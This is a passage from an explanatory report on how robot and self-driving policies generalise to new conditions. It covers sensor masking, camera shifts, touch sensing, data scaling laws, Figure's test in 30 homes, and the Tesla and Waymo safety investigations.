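To prevent it, they randomly hide inputs during training. At each step, the colour features and the point-cloud features each have a 20 per cent chance of being set to zero. The policy therefore has both in 64 per cent of steps, only colour in 16 per cent, only the point cloud in 16 per cent and neither in 4 per cent. To reduce its error in all these cases, it has to learn to use each input without the other. The sighted ANYmal learned to walk with an unreliable map in much the same way.

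The table shows how often simulated arms closed a box under conditions left out of training. The columns differ in how much the researchers varied the scene.

| Policy | No added variation | Materials and table angle | Materials, table angle and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 52% | 20% | 32% |
| Point cloud only | 60% | 77% | 38% |
| Both, without masking | 80% | 67% | 93% |
| Both, with masking | 97% | 95% | 95% |

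Masking improved success in all three columns, but only slightly when the camera position also varied. In that condition, the combined policy did far better than either input alone even without masking, so it had not come to rely on only one of them. The design of the network mattered at least as much as masking, to which Tang and colleagues mainly attribute DIPOLE's advantage. Using a simpler mechanism to combine the two inputs lowered average success across the columns from 96 to 76 per cent, while removing masking lowered it to 80.

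DIPOLE also did best on four real tasks, though not always by much. It picked up a bottle by its 2-centimetre cap in 22 per cent of trials, compared with 18 per cent for a colour-only policy. The researchers then made six further changes, including new containers, a moved tablet computer and flashing coloured lights. DIPOLE succeeded after all six, while the policies with a single type of camera input each succeeded after at most three.

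Random masking does not always work this well. When Lu and colleagues randomly hid the hand's position during training, average success on their eight simulated tasks was 73 per cent, about the same as with no hand position at all.

### When the wrist camera moves

The advantage of a wrist camera depends on the camera staying in the same place on the hand. In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when its position changes, as it can when a laboratory fits a different camera or copies the original mount imperfectly. They used π0.5, a successor to π0, on 40 simulated tasks. They moved only the wrist camera, and in half of the positions they also tilted it by up to 9 degrees.

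| Camera moved by | π0.5 | π0.5 with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| 2 cm | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| 4 cm | 20.9% | 80.5% |
| 6 cm | 6.1% | 58.8% |

On a real arm, the policy without the adapter often brought the object to its usual place in the image instead of between the fingers. If the wrist camera has moved 4 centimetres to the left, an object there is about 4 centimetres to the left of where the fingers will close. With a gripper that opens 8 centimetres, one finger would come down on the middle of the object, which may be why success fell so sharply between shifts of 2 and 4 centimetres. The fixed camera had not moved, but in training the policy had never needed to use it to correct for a moved wrist camera.

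The adapter is a separate network that corrects the image data before it reaches the policy. Lee and colleagues re-rendered simulated demonstrations from many camera positions and trained the adapter to reproduce the data that the original position would have given. The adapter contains 15 small networks specialised for different camera displacements and tilts, and combines them based on the image. The policy needs no further training, and nobody has to measure the camera's position.

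The correction was less effective on the real arm, where the researchers used nine 3D-printed mounts and ten tasks. Moving the camera reduced average success from 78 to 37 per cent without the adapter, and from 80 to 49 per cent with it. The adapter was trained only in simulation, and it cannot restore parts of the scene that are out of view. In some failures, the arm found the object but opened its gripper too early, perhaps because the camera no longer showed clearly whether the gripper was holding anything.

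### Touch and force

Touch sensors can detect a grasp that the camera cannot see. They can also detect whether a plug is fully in its socket. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (VLAs are vision-language-action models) describes the forces during a successful insertion.

The force traces in this 2026 study are at zero while the plug approaches, rise when it touches the socket, fall as it slides in and jump when it is fully seated. If the plug is misaligned, the force builds up against the rim and stays high. If the arm stops pushing too soon, the final jump is missing. A camera may give almost the same image of a seated plug and one that is a millimetre short, so a policy without force sensing could not respond to the difference.

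Under familiar conditions, robots with touch sensing tend to do better in controlled comparisons. *ViTacWorld* (2026) compared policies with and without touch, trained on the same camera images and actions, in 50 real trials per task. The policy with touch did better on all four tasks at every stage of training. In *Touch begins where vision ends* (2025), touch was essential for swiping a card because the card hid the machine from the camera.

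There is less evidence from unfamiliar conditions, and it is more mixed. *OpenViTac* (2026), a benchmark for policies that combine vision and touch, notes that the contribution of touch remains poorly understood because studies use such different sensors, tasks and robots.

One of the clearest tests comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SoTa*. They covered a robot hand with a soft skin containing 202 pressure sensors and trained two policies for each of three tasks, one with touch and one without. Everything else was the same, and each policy had 40 trials per condition. With the training object, touch improved success on all three tasks. With unfamiliar objects and set-ups, the results differed by task:

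| Task | Effect of touch in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|
| Turning a box | Large improvement |
| Inserting a plug | No improvement |
| Lifting one cup from a stack | Lower success than with vision alone |

Yang and colleagues suggest that this depends on how similar the touch readings are from one object to the next. Turning a box requires broad, steady contact, which may produce much the same readings with a larger box. Lifting a thin cup requires contact at a few small points, which shift with the cup's shape. Each robot policy had trained with only one object per task, so it could learn a pattern of pressure specific to that object. Touch readings therefore depend on the object's shape, even though they don't depend on the surroundings.

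Results from a robot hand that grasps without a camera support the same conclusion. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026), the main policy succeeded in 60.4 per cent of attempts with objects from its training and 43.2 per cent with new ones.

More varied experience of touch reduced the problem in Yang and colleagues' experiments. People wore a glove with the same layout of pressure sensors and performed each task 150 times, using three objects instead of one. These recordings contained no robot actions, so the researchers used them only to teach the network to recognise phases of the task, such as "approach the box". Average success over all eight test conditions rose from 22.8 to 45.9 per cent, and success improved in all five unfamiliar ones. Neither the human videos without the touch data nor the same extra training on robot data alone produced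 this gain. The researchers trained only one policy per method and task, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Touch can also help train a robot that will work without it. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a camera-only policy learned to copy a teacher that had both vision and touch. Across four real tasks, its average success rate was 22.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary camera-only policy's and 3.75 points lower than the teacher's, so it kept about 86 per cent of the teacher's advantage. Much of what the teacher had learned, such as how to approach and press, did not require feeling the contact each time. When the right action depends on a force that doesn't show in the image, the student faces the same imitation gap as any robot that copies a teacher with better sensors.

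## How success in new places grows with varied training data

After training in eight scenes, the fisheye-camera policy could reliably lift cups in new ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examined how many training places and objects a policy needs before it works almost anywhere. This study was much larger, with over 40,000 human demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robot arms.

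### A power law for new places

The researchers recorded demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which is far easier to carry from place to place than a robot. They focused on two tasks. In one, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad.

For each task, the researchers collected three sets of data: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments with a different object in each. They recorded about 120 demonstrations per object or environment, then trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects or environments. Every test used objects or environments that were not in the training data. A tester gave each step of the task up to 3 points, and the researchers rescaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. They mixed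 trials of different policies in random order to reduce the tester's bias.

New objects were easier to handle than new environments. Policies trained with eight objects scored above 0.8 with new ones, and those trained with 32 scored above 0.9. Scores in new environments rose more slowly at first.

In all three sets, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − S = βN^α

where S is the score, N is the number of training objects, environments or environment-object pairs, and β and α are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Because α is negative, the shortfall shrinks as N grows.

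For the mouse task, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 in new environments with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. A policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933. Reaching 0.99 would therefore take 37 times as many pairs to make the shortfall from a perfect score 6.7 times smaller. This implies that α is about −0.53, so halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many pairs. The theoretical bound for N training environments shrinks at a similar rate, in proportion to 1/√N.

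The researchers have not tested the prediction of 1,191 pairs, and they fitted each curve to only six points. They also assumed that the shortfall can shrink to zero. If the gripper could never hold certain mice, for example, and this lowered the score by 0.02, no number of environments would raise the score to 0.99.

### More places or more demonstrations

Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, or 400, 800 and 1,600 in total for 8, 16 and 32 pairs. Using several objects per environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference once there were 16. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many environments as possible, with one new object and 50 demonstrations in each.

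Suppose a team can collect 1,600 demonstrations of the mouse task. It could record 50 in each of 32 places or 120 in each of about 13. By the power law, the shortfall would be about 1.6 times as large with 13 places as with 32. The extra demonstrations in each place show the same table, lighting and background, so they do little to rule out shortcuts that depend on these.

The researchers tried their method on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight new environments, the policies succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials with the towel and 90 per cent with the charger. Success rates on the original tasks were 85 per cent for pouring and 92.5 per cent for the mouse. Success varied widely between environments. For pouring, the standard deviation across the eight environments was 19 percentage points.

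Thirty-two places were enough only because the network that processed the policies' images had already learned from a large collection of other images. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the robot task, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. When they kept the pretrained network but did not let it change during robot training, the score was 0.00.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the mouse task in *RoboPocket*, using a handheld gripper built around a smartphone. They collected 1,600 demonstrations in 32 environments, using 47 combinations of mouse and mouse pad, with two combinations per environment and 25 demonstrations of each. Performance again followed a power law, with correlations of −0.962 and −0.882, where −1 would be a perfect fit. But they tested the policies in only three scenes, so the result is better evidence for the general trend than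 for any particular number of environments.

Their phone app also lets people look for weaknesses in a policy without a robot. It draws the policy's planned movement over the camera image, and the user records a correction wherever the movement looks wrong. Across four other tasks, demonstrations collected this way were up to twice as efficient as those collected without looking for weaknesses. The gain came from choosing situations that the policy handled badly, which counting environments does not measure.

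In one of these experiments, four people corrected a block-sorting policy that had trained in four rooms. The table compares three ways of collecting corrections.

| Corrections | Score in room 4 | Average score in the other rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 48 in room 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 12 in each room | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Spreading the corrections across rooms improved performance in the other rooms but slightly reduced it in room 4. However, some of the corrections came from those other rooms, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a fifth room.

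### Whole homes and many kinds of data

A household robot needs one policy for many tasks, and few companies can collect 50 demonstrations of every task in every kind of home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model that trains on several kinds of data to reduce this burden. Only about 400 hours came from mobile robots like those in the tests. The rest included:

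- recordings from stationary robot arms in many other homes
- the data behind the company's earlier model, π0, from various kinds of robot
- images and text from the web, including questions about pictures
- examples that label a scene with the next step, such as "pick up the pillow" for an unmade bed
- recordings of people talking a robot through a task step by step.

During use, the model first writes the next step in words and then produces one second of joint movements to carry it out. Web data can therefore improve the model's choice of steps even though it contains no robot movements.

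Physical Intelligence also trained versions with one source of data removed. The table shows the average success rate on the individual parts of each task, such as putting one object in the right place.

| Training data | Familiar conditions | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without the earlier π0 data | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

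The two tests differed in difficulty, so results are comparable only within a column. Web data made almost no difference in familiar conditions but added 20 points with new kinds of object. The recordings from other homes mattered most in both tests, although they came from robots that could not move around. Removing a source reduces the amount of data as well as its variety, so the table does not separate the two effects.

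The company then varied the number of environments in the mobile robots' data while keeping the other data sources. Performance in new homes rose steadily with the number of environments. At about 100, it approached the performance of a version that had also trained on data from the test homes. That version's failures cannot come from the homes being unfamiliar, so once the two versions perform about equally, most of the remaining failures must have other causes, and collecting data from more homes would not fix them.

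The figure of 100 excludes the homes where the stationary arms had worked. A company with data from only 100 homes should expect worse results. π0.5 could put away dishes, make a bed and wipe up a spill in homes it had never seen, but Physical Intelligence says it is far from perfect and often makes mistakes, both in choosing steps and in carrying them out.

### When videos of people start to help

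People can film themselves in many more homes than engineers can visit with robots. But human hands look and move differently from robot grippers, so a policy may not learn from such videos. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that π0.5 could learn from them without any special technique. Physical Intelligence treated the person as one more kind of robot, whose actions were the 3D positions of the hands, and mixed the videos with related robot data in a final stage of training.

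The researchers tested the policy on four situations that appeared only in the human videos. In one, the robot data covered placing eggs in cartons, while the videos showed people sorting eggs by colour into different cartons. In another, the robot data covered tidying many bedrooms, while the videos showed where things belonged on one particular dresser. Adding the videos roughly doubled the average score.

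To find out why this worked, the researchers repeated the final stage with models pretrained on different shares of the robot data, from none to all of it. The benefit of human video emerged as pretraining became larger and more varied. In the egg task, the policy without human video stopped benefiting from more robot pretraining at about 60 per cent of the dataset, while the policy with human video kept improving.

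The networks' internal representations suggest an explanation. With little or no robot pretraining, the network represented images of people and images of robots completely differently. With varied pretraining, the representations overlapped, so what the network learned from human hands could also apply to grippers. Earlier research had often made the two kinds of image match deliberately, for example by using generative models to turn human hands into robot hands. Here the overlap emerged without any such step, and the human videos were the same in every case. However, the experiment increased the amount and variety of robot data together, so it does not show which mattered more.

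These videos came from the situations in which the robot later worked. The result therefore offers a cheaper way to prepare a robot for a particular dresser, because a person with a wearable camera can collect the data. To work in a home nobody has filmed, a robot must generalize beyond the situations in the videos.

### New scenes and new objects

Training in more places helps most when a new place differs from the training places in the same ways that they differ from each other. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying scenes and objects separately in a simulator, where a robot arm had to pick up 18 kinds of object, each in about 55 household scenes. The study started with π0.5, which succeeded in roughly 30 per cent of attempts at the training tasks, and improved it through practice.

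The researchers compared three ways of learning from practice:

- *Imitating successes* trains the policy to copy its own successful attempts.
- *Choosing the best action* leaves the policy unchanged but trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. The policy proposes 32 actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate.
- *Training with the critic* changes the policy itself so that it produces actions the critic rates highly.

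Increasing the number of scenes from 1 to 16, with a box as the only object, raised success in unseen scenes by 31 percentage points with the first method and 36.5 with the second. But with unseen objects, both methods initially made the policy worse than before practice. As the number of scenes grew, performance recovered when the method was choosing the best action, but not when it was imitating successes. Even training with the critic, the strongest method overall, hardly improved on the original policy with unseen objects.

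The researchers then varied the object instead, with one scene for each. After practice with one or four objects, choosing the best action did worse than the original policy on unseen objects, but after practice with eight it did better. With eight training tasks in total, success in unseen scenes was 6.6 points higher when the scene had been varied than when the object had, and success with unseen objects was 9.4 points higher when the object had been varied.

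A new scene mostly changes what the camera sees, while the right movement stays much the same, so the policy has to learn to ignore the change. A new object can require a different grasp, which the policy can't learn from training in more kitchens if they all contain the same box. Varying the objects eventually helped with unseen scenes too, probably because each object came with its own scene.

The similarity between objects may explain why the 2024 study instead found new objects easier than new environments. The objects in each of its tests belonged to one category, such as bottles or computer mice, so one way of grasping could work for nearly all of them, whereas Korniak and colleagues tested knives after practice with ladles, pots and cups. In their tests, success with forks and knives rose when the researchers added spatulas, which need a similar grasp, to the training set, and levelled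 off when they later added less similar objects.

When the numbers of scenes and objects grew together, up to 12 objects with 12 scenes each, training with the critic raised success by as much as 58 points in unseen scenes and 39 points with unseen objects. For wine bottles, however, this method did far worse than the original policy, although choosing the best action did better. In a different set of tasks, practice on up to 64 tasks produced no improvement on unseen ones with unfamiliar layouts, movements and goals. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

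### Learning to ignore the camera's position

Some kinds of variety do not require robot practice. A camera's position changes the image but not the task, so still images can teach a policy to ignore it. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) generated many images of motionless simulated scenes with different viewpoints, lighting and surrounding objects, and used them alongside ordinary robot demonstrations.

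Their method trains the image-processing part of the policy to recognise when two images show the same situation. Suppose it converts two images into lists of numbers u and v. If the images show the same situation, the training penalty is

‖u − v‖²

which is smallest when the lists are identical. If they show different situations, the penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − ‖u − v‖²)

which disappears once the lists are far enough apart. Without the second penalty, the network could give every image the same list and learn nothing. Further exercises train it to work out how the camera moved between two images and where the important objects are.

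With ten variations of each situation, success from unfamiliar viewpoints rose from 27 per cent with 100 scenes to 43 per cent with 10,000, or about 2.4 percentage points for each doubling. Extra images helped more when they added variations of each situation than when they added scenes. With 10,000 scenes, success was 38 per cent with five variations, 43 per cent with ten and 48 per cent with twenty. Each doubling of variations therefore added 5 points, about twice as much as doubling the number of scenes.

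No robot practised in the 10,000 scenes, and they contained no examples of how to move, so they are not comparable with the 32 environments in the mouse task. They could help a robot recognise a cup from a new angle but not teach it to grasp a new kind of cup. The researchers did not focus on new objects.

Varied data also helped much more when training directed the policy's attention to the variation. In tests with a real arm, the researchers added part of DROID, a public collection of robot recordings from many places, to the training data. Ordinary training on this data left success from new viewpoints at around 20 to 30 per cent. With the extra penalties, success on the same data reached 60 per cent for putting a pen in a cup and 70 per cent for putting a book in a container. Each method had only 20 trials, but the difference is large. DROID contains two camera views of each moment, which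 may be too few for a policy to learn about viewpoints from demonstrations alone.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

By September 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure was ready to test how far human video could replace data from the homes where a robot will work. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put robots to work there without new training. The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5 and had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. A version without pretraining on human data succeeded in 9 per cent.

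The human data comes from an app through which people in more than 100 countries film themselves at home or at work. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, each 1,000 hours of the resulting dataset, Index, contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects that people handle and 116 environments. To preserve this variety, the company discards clips that closely resemble earlier ones and rebalances the rest by task.

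腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robots had never been in the homes, and that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in their task-specific training data. An AI model and human reviewers checked this before the trials. But Helix 2.5 had trained on all three chores in other places, so the test was zero-shot for homes and objects but not for tasks. 爱范儿's remark that the robots handled each home almost out of thin air is an overstatement.

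The chores may also appear in the human videos. No chore made up more than 1.90 per cent of the pretraining data, which shows that Figure did not build the dataset around the test. But even a small share of a dataset this large can be many hours of video. Figure reports that 30 minutes of video are uploaded every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Before any filtering, 1.9 per cent of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours.

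The robot got no credit for doing part of a chore. To tidy a room, for example, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also failed if a person stepped in for safety. All-or-nothing scoring makes modest differences in skill look large. If success with one toy didn't affect success with another, a robot tidying 14 toys would need to succeed with about 96 per cent of them to complete 56 per cent of rooms. A robot that succeeded with 84 per cent would complete only 9 per cent of rooms. The 56 per cent is therefore not comparable with π0.5's scores, which gave credit for each part of a task.

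The number of trials is large for an experiment in real homes. If they were all independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But trials in the same home probably have similar results, since one awkward bed can spoil several attempts. If every trial in a home had the same result, there would be only 30 independent results and the margin would be about 18 points. Even then, 56 per cent would be far above 9. A sample of homes from one region is weaker evidence about homes elsewhere, which may have different beds, rooms and floors.

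Both versions had the same task-specific data, network design and training settings, so the comparison is good evidence that the human data helped. But the version without it started from random values, with no pretraining at all. In the 2024 experiments, a policy without pretrained vision also scored almost nothing. Figure's comparison shows that pretraining on Index is much better than none. To show that Index is better than images and text from the web, the company would have to compare the Index version with one that started from an existing vision-language model, as its previous model, Helix 02, did.

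Figure compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it was tested. In 30 unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task-specific data. This resembles the π0.5 result, in which a model trained on varied enough data caught up with one trained on data from the test homes. The Helix comparison is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in more than their training places. A more direct check would be to compare Helix 2.5's success in the 30 homes with its success in the places where it was trained on the chores.

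爱范儿 reports that the videos left many viewers unimpressed because they saw only a robot folding towels, making beds and picking things up, which other robots had done before. It replies that those robots had not done these tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes without first collecting data there. Speed is a more serious objection. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) found that folding four towels took more than five minutes. It also describes a robot that missed the last item on the floor and tried again from another angle, so at least some first failures did not end a trial. Figure says it has not solved the problem of general-purpose humanoids, and presents the test as early evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new settings.

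The company also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. With each doubling, the models became steadily better at predicting the robot's next action, and the results from the smaller datasets accurately predicted the result from the largest. These results measure prediction error rather than completed chores, and the 2024 researchers found that such error often failed to track performance on a real robot. The trend therefore cannot be used to work out how much more data Helix would need to raise its success rate from 56 to, say, 90 per cent.

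Physical Intelligence's policies learned from human video only after varied robot training, while Figure's Helix 2.5 started with human video and learned from robot data afterwards. Neither company's experiments explain this difference, which may come from the amount of human data or from the robots, since a humanoid with hands moves more like a person than an arm with a gripper does.

HomeBody, a Stanford system from the same month, instead uses a general AI model and a library of skills to work in an unseen kitchen. This could reduce the amount of robot data needed for planning, because a general model's training already covers facts such as dirty plates belonging in the sink. The skills themselves still need variety, because a drawer-opening skill that has worked with only one type of handle may fail on another, however good the plan.

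## Evidence from driverless cars on the road

Cars provide the largest record of learned robot behaviour in conditions that no experimenter controls. Figure's test in unfamiliar homes consisted of 420 trials, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. Tesla's driving software, which a human driver has to supervise, runs on far more cars. The two companies also made opposite choices about sensors, though comparing their records may not show whether a car needs more than cameras.

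### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. The argument for using all three is that they fail in different conditions. Cameras capture signs, colours and brake lights, but software has to infer distance from the image. Lidar measures distance directly and supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog and thick dust scatter the beam. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust, and it measures how fast an object is approaching. But its image is coarse, and many car radars have trouble distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a metal sign.

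Tesla also used to combine cameras with radar. It began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that conflicting readings confuse the system and create more risk than a single type of sensor, according to 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an AI-generated summary of public information. But 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that Musk once wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, and that no radar good enough was available.

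The argument about conflict is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in low sun a camera misses 5 per cent of stopped vehicles and a radar independently misses 10 per cent. Each also reports a non-existent vehicle on 1 per cent of clear stretches of road. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle misses only 0.5 per cent of stopped vehicles, but it brakes needlessly on about 2 per cent of clear stretches, twice as often as with the camera alone. A car that brakes only when both sensors report a vehicle hardly ever brakes needlessly, but it misses 14.5 per cent of stopped vehicles.

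Both rules are crude. A policy trained with both sensors could rely on the radar mainly when the image is washed out, much as the sighted ANYmal learned when to use its map of the ground. Musk's argument therefore depends on how hard it is to find such a policy, and the robot arms that did worse with an extra input show that this can be difficult.

Tesla also argues from the size of its training data. In a public post reproduced in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the company said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that its software can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". At that rate, the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day and would match Waymo's total driverless mileage in less than a day and a half. But extra miles help only if the camera's images depend on what is ahead. If glare makes an empty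 lane and a stopped lorry look the same, the theoretical limit on a camera-only car applies however far the fleet drives.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was in use. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions. By March 2026 the agency had linked the problem to nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to Just Auto, it was examining six more.

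The agency had also narrowed the alleged defect to the FSD system that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, this system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes of this type, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

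At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 29 metres per second, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 96 metres to stop. For the driver to stop in time, an alert has to come more than three seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

Cameras may be unable to show a vehicle behind a cloud of dust, but they can show the dust. A camera-only car could therefore respond safely by slowing down and alerting the driver early, if it has been trained to recognise poor visibility. However, a system sensitive enough to catch every dangerous case will also raise many false alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes had made the software miss more real hazards. It also asked why Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024.

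Tesla started developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Judging by its name, the technique presumably uses the camera sensor's raw measurements of light, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover light that dust has blocked. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the technique.

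The investigation covers 3,203,754 cars and is now an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", with a reply due by 12 August. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. 试驾备忘录 describes the case as still open on 5 December 2026. NHTSA has not established that radar would have prevented the crashes, and the existence of a document with that title does not establish it.

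### Waymo's failures with more sensors

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. It says that the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

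A car that steers between cones has probably detected them as objects. Its software either failed to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane or gave the closure too little weight. Another lidar unit would fix neither problem. Waymo kept the same sensors and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also got better at identifying planned closures in advance, so the car has less to infer on the road.

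Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in every market.

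Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic, and Waymo had already corrected the software. The table compares these failures with two earlier ones.

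| Failure | Did the cars detect the hazard? |
|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, from 2025 | Yes, in the case Waymo describes: the car slowed for the bus, then moved off too soon |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes: the cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | They did not recognise the closures |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Waymo gives failed recognition, wrong priorities or both |
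| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Not established |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | Probably: the cars did not stay stopped |

The school-bus case is the most detailed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus in September 2025, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covered only software released from 20 August 2025 until a corrected version on 5 November, so Waymo attributed the fault to the software. But the correction may not have been enough. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began the query in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

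An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns roads with higher speed limits, where a car might slow for water but not stop. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. These changes keep the cars away from the hazard without requiring them to handle it better.

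Both the school-bus and the construction-zone failures continued after software updates. The updates may have covered the situations Waymo had studied but not enough of the variations its cars met later. Another possible explanation is that the cars drove more miles near buses and closures. Without those mileage figures, nobody can tell whether the failure rate rose or fell.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

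None of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. Those statistics are very favourable. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison works as follows:

1. Waymo counts the crashes of its driverless cars, using the reports that it has to file with NHTSA. It includes crashes that were another driver's fault.
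2. It estimates how often human drivers crash in the areas where its cars operate.
3. It multiplies this human rate, r, by its own mileage, M, to find the expected number of crashes.
4. It compares the expected number with its actual number, C.

The reduction is

1 − C / (r × M)

Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The other figures in the table are calculated from these and are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

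| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The figure for serious crashes is based on only about three events. Because of chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if the human crash rate is exactly right. The figure for all injury crashes is much more precise.

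The human crash rate depends on which streets it covers. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the city centre, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is 4. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, the right comparison is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, and using 4 would make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo (2025) includes in its public data a "dynamic benchmark" that adjusts the human rate to where its cars drive. The adjustment cannot remove every difference. For example, a company that suspends service in bad weather avoids conditions in which some people still have to drive.

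An outside study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. It found that the Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The two percentages measure different types of crash over different periods, so they do not conflict.

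This is strong evidence that Waymo's system as a whole crashes less than human drivers where it operates, but it does not show how much of the reduction comes from lidar and radar. A computer never gets drunk, tired or distracted, so with any adequate set of sensors it would avoid many of the crashes that human drivers have.

### New cities and snow

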